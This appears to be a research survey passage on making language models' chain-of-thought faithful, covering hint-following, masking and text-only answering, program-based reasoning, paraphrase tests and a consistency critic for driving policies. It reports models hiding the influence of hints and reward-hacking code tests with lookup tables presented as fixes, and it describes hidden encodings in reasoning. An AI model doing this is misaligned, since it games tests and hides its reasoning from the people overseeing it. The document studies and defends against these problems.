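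Distinguishing these two models requires evidence from inside them. Li and colleagues used one such kind of evidence, the effects of replacing activations, as training labels. If changing the part of the network that works out an answer has no effect on the output when a hint is present, that part probably isn't contributing to the output. But it may still have worked out A before the hint overrode it, so researchers would also have to check whether the activations contain A.

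## Making the answer depend on the written reasoning

A language model rewarded for predictive explanations can still work out its answer directly from the prompt. Other methods block this direct route, or discourage the model from learning it, so that the answer has to depend on the written reasoning. Jia and colleagues tried this without changing the reward or adding a simulator.

### A hint worth one bit

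For a prompt P, reasoning C and answer A, their sufficiency condition requires H(A|C) to be low, completeness requires I(P;A|C) to be close to zero, and necessity requires that changing C changes A. Suppose, for example, that every prompt contains a hint, "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and the model always gives the hinted answer. The answer then carries one bit of information.

| Reasoning | Where the model gets its answer | Uncertainty about A, given C | What P adds | Effect of reversing the hint in C |
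|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the hint | Prompt | 1 bit | 1 bit | – |
| States the hint | Prompt | 0 bits | 0 bits | None |
| States the hint | Reasoning | 0 bits | 0 bits | Reverses the answer |

Reasoning that states the hint meets both information conditions, even if the model still copies its answer from the prompt. Only editing the reasoning would show whether the answer came from it.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for ordinary text. Jia and colleagues estimate H(A|C) from another model's uncertainty about the answer given the reasoning. For the other two conditions, they measure how much tiny changes to each word's representation affect the answer, then compare the prompt's share of the total effect with the reasoning's share.

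They checked these measures on two models that answered science questions with hints. When a hint changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so in 54.3%. The measures also rated Qwen as more faithful. An alternative measure of necessity, based on blocking the answer's access to the reasoning, ranked the models in the wrong order. This is weak support, because even a meaningless measure has an even chance of ranking two models correctly.

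### Four changes to the training update

In training with outcome rewards, Jia and colleagues left the model's attempts and their scores alone. They changed only the update that makes successful attempts more likely, in one of four ways:

- **Update mask:** the answer's positions cannot attend to the prompt while the computer recalculates the answer's probability for the update. Their attention weights on the prompt are exactly zero.
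- **Gradient mask:** the model calculates with full attention, but the training signal does not flow back through the attention links from answer to prompt. The links still work, but the answer's loss no longer strengthens them directly.
- **Reasoning-only gradients:** only the computations at reasoning positions contribute to the parameter changes. The answer's loss still reaches them, because the answer attends to the reasoning.
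- **Adversarial perturbation:** the prompt's internal representation receives a small change, δ = ε · sign(∇L), chosen to increase the loss L. The model then trains on this altered version, which makes a shortcut from the prompt less dependable.

These changes apply only during training. The finished model has full access to the prompt when it answers, so only what it has learned can keep it from bypassing its written reasoning and using the prompt directly.

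### Cheating that became visible

The first experiment used arithmetic problems with a hint such as "A Stanford professor guessed 12". The hint was right 75% of the time, so a model could score 75% by always following it. With ordinary training, Gemma 3 1B increasingly followed wrong hints but rarely included the hinted number in its reasoning. All four changes made it include the number much more often. With reasoning-only gradients, it also got many more problems right when the hint was wrong, so it had partly learned to calculate.

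Counting hinted numbers is an imprecise test, because a correct calculation also produces the number whenever the hint is right. Jia and colleagues altered the number in either the prompt or the reasoning and compared the effects on the answer. Ordinary training made the prompt more and more influential. With the two masks or reasoning-only gradients, the reasoning had about as much influence as the prompt, or more. The results for adversarial perturbation were less consistent. A model that relies equally on both still uses the direct route from prompt to answer, so the training changes reduced use of the shortcut but did not eliminate it.

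In the second experiment, Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters had to repair faulty programs. The reward depended on tests that the models could see, so they could cheat by writing a lookup table that listed the test inputs with their expected outputs. With every training method, the 4-billion-parameter model soon passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of hidden ones, and it used more lookup tables as training went on.

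After ordinary training, the reasoning almost never contained the lookup table, and the gradient mask did not help. The other three changes made the table appear much more often, and reasoning-only gradients did so most reliably. The larger model showed the same pattern. In one example, the model drafted the table in its reasoning but presented it as a corrected version of the program. A person checking the reasoning could see the cheating, although the model did not call it that.

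For the third experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 test problems. They compared only ordinary training and reasoning-only gradients, because both masks required too many computing resources at this scale. The masks are incompatible with the software that makes attention efficient, and the resources they require grow with the square of the text's length. They had been practical for the 12-billion-parameter model on code repair, where responses had at most 2,048 tokens, compared with 10,000 for the mathematics problems.

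Both versions of Qwen were equally accurate without hints and followed wrong hints about equally often. With ordinary training, the model's reasoning revealed the influence of hints less often as training continued. With reasoning-only gradients, about 90% of the reasoning that led to a hinted answer reflected the hint, at least implicitly. Reasoning-only gradients therefore made the influence of hints easier to see, even for a kind of hint absent from training, but did not make the model follow hints less often.

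### What an attention mask lets through

Even when the answer is blocked from attending to the prompt, it can still depend on information that the written reasoning doesn't state. As a transformer writes its reasoning, each position attends to the prompt and stores vectors that later positions can use. If the prompt hints at either "yes" or "no" and the model writes "Let me think" in both cases, the vectors stored at "think" can still differ. An answer that attends only to the reasoning can then recover the hint, even though someone reading the reasoning couldn't tell which hint was given.

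Mu, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, used this property to save computation. They inserted a special token after each instruction and trained the model with a mask that hid the instruction from everything after the token. The token was always the same, so its text conveyed nothing about the instruction, but its vectors carried most of the instruction's content. ChatGPT compared a 7-billion-parameter model's responses to new instructions with those of a version that had access to the full instruction. The model with one special token won 49.7% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality, while a model that never received the instruction won 25.4%.

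That training directly rewarded compression, so it shows what vectors can carry, not what they usually carry in written reasoning. But the update mask creates a similar incentive, because a model can lower its loss by passing the hint through either the words or the vectors.

In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a mask leaves prompt information in these vectors. Unlike Jia and colleagues, they keep the mask on when the trained model answers. They also train the model to give the answer that a piece of reasoning supports, even if that answer is wrong, the question contains a misleading hint, or the question is missing.

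To test whether the question influenced the answer directly, they kept the reasoning text fixed and replaced the question. On easy multiple-choice science questions, this changed 35.8% of the original Llama-3.1-8B's answers. The figure was 23.0% after the special training alone, 1.8% with the mask alone and 0.2% with both. With both, the model was also slightly more accurate than the original (94.4% against 92.2%).

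On true-or-false questions, by contrast, replacing the question changed 65.0% of the answers even when the mask hid all of it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of judging a statement that is hidden from the model, and in their main experiments they hid only 80% of such questions. But random guessing would change at most about half of the answers, and the reasoning text stayed the same, so the new question must have influenced the answer through the vectors. On multiple-choice questions, the reasoning probably identifies the right option more clearly, so the vectors have less to add.

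### Answers from the text alone

Deleting the prompt and reprocessing the reasoning as plain text removes these vectors. When Wang and colleagues did this with their trained model instead of using the mask, accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 93.8% on the easy science questions and from 86.8% to 85.6% on the harder ones. The words therefore contained almost everything the model needed to answer these questions.

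Wang and colleagues still prefer the mask, because the text-only version did worse on most of their faithfulness tests. For example, replacing the question changed 20.2% of its answers on the easy questions. But a new question should not affect a model that receives only the reasoning, so random sampling or differences in the answer options may explain those changes. The text-only design gives the stronger guarantee, since I(P;A|C) is zero if the answering step receives only the reasoning.

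Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, trained models under this restriction. "Markovian" means that the next step depends only on the current state, which here is the written reasoning. One model writes the reasoning and then answers from it without the question. The reward for reasoning C is

R = ln π(A|C) − ln π′(A|C′)

Here A is the correct answer, π is the model in training, and π′ is the original model with its own reasoning C′. If the trained model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 and the original gives it 0.2, the reward is ln 4, about 1.39. A penalty keeps the reasoning similar to what the original model would write, and a limit of 50 to 150 tokens keeps it short.

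The table compares Llama 3.1 8B after this training with a version that could also see the question when answering. All figures are percentages of right answers.

| Task | Before training | Trained with the question visible | Trained to answer from text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 19.6 | 63.3 | 57.1 |
| Simple word problems (SVAMP) | 18.0 | 43.3 | 42.3 |
| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0 | 97.0 | 98.0 |
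| Science (ARC-Challenge) | 36.1 | 78.6 | 79.9 |
| Exams in many subjects (MMLU) | 21.4 | 68.7 | 55.5 |

The restriction barely lowered scores on three tasks, but it lowered them by 6 points on school mathematics and 13 on the exams. The results of training also depended on the model. Qwen3 4B improved from 13.0% to 71.6% on school mathematics but only from 0% to 0.5% on long additions.

Viteri and colleagues then damaged the reasoning, for instance by deleting words or replacing letters. On the science questions, the text-only model's accuracy fell 25 percentage points more than that of the model that could see the question. This gap follows largely from the design, because a model with the question can work out the answer again. On long additions, accuracy fell about equally for both models. Both evidently needed the written sums, so the task itself made the answer depend on the reasoning.

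A text-only design can still produce an empty explanation. If the written reasoning is just "The answer is B" and the answering step copies it, the reasoning is sufficient, complete and necessary, but it does not show how the model chose B. Viteri and colleagues accept that a model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write reasoning to justify it. They consider this unlikely for problems the model cannot solve without written steps, and they do not claim full faithfulness.

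### Programs that compute the answer

A model has less room to jump to an answer without explanation when it writes its reasoning as a program. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) prompted a language model to translate each question into a program with comments. A solver, such as a Python interpreter, then ran the program to get the answer. For "Would a pear sink in water?", the model supplied the densities of pears and water, and the solver compared them.

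With OpenAI's Codex, now an old model, this raised accuracy on school mathematics from 63.3% with ordinary chain-of-thought to 72.3%, and on questions about family relationships from 48.5% to 58.9%. When the model had to predict the result of its own program instead of running it, accuracy on school mathematics fell by 50.8 percentage points, which shows that accuracy there depended heavily on running the program.

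The method did worse on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge, where accuracy fell from 72.5% to 63.0%. Syntax mistakes in the program accounted for 29% of the errors on questions that only ordinary chain-of-thought got right. Human raters judged the reasoning fully correct for only 66.7% of the right answers on StrategyQA, compared with over 90% for mathematics. In one case, the model correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's conquests, but its reasoning included the claim that Pakistan contains Afghanistan and India.

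The solver's answer follows exactly from the program, but nothing shows why the model wrote that program. A lender's model could write "approve if income exceeds $40,000" for southern applicants and use $30,000 for northern ones. Each program would accurately show how the solver reached its decision, but not that the applicant's postcode influenced the threshold. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation stage remains opaque.

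The comments have a weaker connection to the answer than the code does, because the solver ignores them. They can influence the code as the model writes it, and removing them greatly reduced accuracy on the family relationships. But a finished program would give the same answer if someone replaced all its comments with false ones.

Translation can also lose information that people take for granted. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a rule that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and the fact that Harry read *Walden*. If the translation omits that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book, the solver cannot conclude that Harry gained knowledge. *Logic-LM* (2023) therefore guarantees faithful reasoning only if the model has formulated the problem correctly. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) relaxed the strict logical rules, partly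 because translation errors remain common.

### Dependence without the usual meaning

An answer can depend entirely on the written reasoning without depending on what the words mean to a reader. In the one-bit example, a model could write "Hmm" when the hint is "yes" and "Well" when it is "no", then turn that word back into the answer. Like label encoding in models that select words, this code would pass every test of whether the answer depends on the written reasoning.

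Training the writing and answering steps together makes such a code possible. Viteri and colleagues expect their penalty for unusual reasoning to discourage it. Wang and colleagues' training protects against it differently, because the model learns to answer from reasoning that another model wrote in ordinary language.

Researchers can check the reasoning for a code by having another model paraphrase it, then having the original model answer from the paraphrase. If the paraphrase replaces both "Hmm" and "Well" with "Let me think", the original model can only guess, and the share of answers that match the hint falls from 100% to 50%. If the reasoning had plainly stated the hint, a good paraphrase would preserve the answer. Deleting words at random wouldn't separate the two cases, because it destroys an ordinary argument as well as a code.

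A paraphrase test may reject sound reasoning if a careless rewrite changes a number. It can also miss a code that depends on which facts the model mentions, because even a careful paraphrase keeps those facts.

Another check is to use an independent reader, a person or model that did not train with the writer and so could not have learned a private code. With the "Hmm" and "Well" code, the trained model has no uncertainty about the answer, while an independent reader still has one bit. Viteri and colleagues gave Llama's reasoning on school mathematics to Mistral, Phi-3.5 and GPT-2. As training made the reasoning more useful to Llama, it also became more useful to the other three. GPT-2 is a small, early model, so they argue that it could not have deciphered a sophisticated code.

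This is good evidence that the text conveyed answers in ordinary language, but weaker evidence about the steps. One of Llama's solutions to a long addition included the sentence "The answer is 761", which would help any reader even if the calculation before it was wrong. A stricter version of the test removes the final answer first, as Yu and colleagues did for their measure of sufficiency.

Neither test detects a false reason that supports the right decision, such as the lender's stated reason of "long employment" for every northerner. An independent reader would expect the same approvals, and a paraphrase such as "has kept the same job for years" would lead to the same decision. To find the problem, someone has to compare the reason with the applicants' records, which do not cover employment.

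### Checking the reasoning of driving policies

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, built this kind of comparison into training for self-driving cars. Their models, called policies in robotics, receive camera images and write a description of the scene, a reason for the next move and a manoeuvre such as "turn right". They then output a path for the car.

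The researchers first compared 200 pairs of responses from Alpamayo, an existing driving model, before and after reinforcement learning. The predicted path often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse, so better driving was not a reliable sign of better reasoning.

They then trained a critic called Pinocchio to check five links. It judges whether the description fits the image, the reason fits the description, the manoeuvre fits the reason, and the path fits both the manoeuvre and the reason. The new policy's reward combined the accuracy of the path, a reward for using the required format, and

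Σ ln c_i

where c_i is the probability the critic gives to link i being consistent. Five links at 0.9 contribute −0.53. If one of them drops to 0.1, the total falls to −2.72, so a single contradiction is costly.

The table shows results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training on scenes from the United States. Path error is the average distance from an expert driver's path, and the last three columns give the percentage of consistent responses.

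| Training | Path error | All five links | Image and description | Reason and path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 | 27.7 | 48.0 | 43.2 |
| Reward for path accuracy | 4.17 | 43.4 | 51.7 | 59.1 |
| Reward for matching expert reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5 | 76.9 | 64.8 |
| Reward from Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4 | 69.2 | 71.1 |

Pinocchio gave the highest overall consistency, and its path error was about 4% higher than the most accurate policy's. Comparison with expert reasoning worked better for matching the description to the image, which was harder for the critic to judge. Google's Gemini supplied both the labels that trained the critic and the judgements in this table, so some of the improvement may reflect Gemini's standards. In a check of 100 responses, Gemini's judgements matched the majority view of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link.

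Foutter and colleagues note that a driving policy could compute its path directly from the image, without using its written reasoning, and still write reasoning that fits the path perfectly. Showing that the path depends on the reasoning would require an intervention, such as replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" in the reasoning and checking whether the car turns. They consider such an intervention impractical as a training objective.

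The researchers tested how policies reacted to changes in the scene itself by adding hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 images. The policy trained with Pinocchio responded with appropriate reasoning and an appropriate path that agreed with each other in 7.6% of the scenes (about five). Alpamayo, the best of the other policies, did so in 4.6% (about three). These counts are too small to establish that training for consistency made the policy safer.
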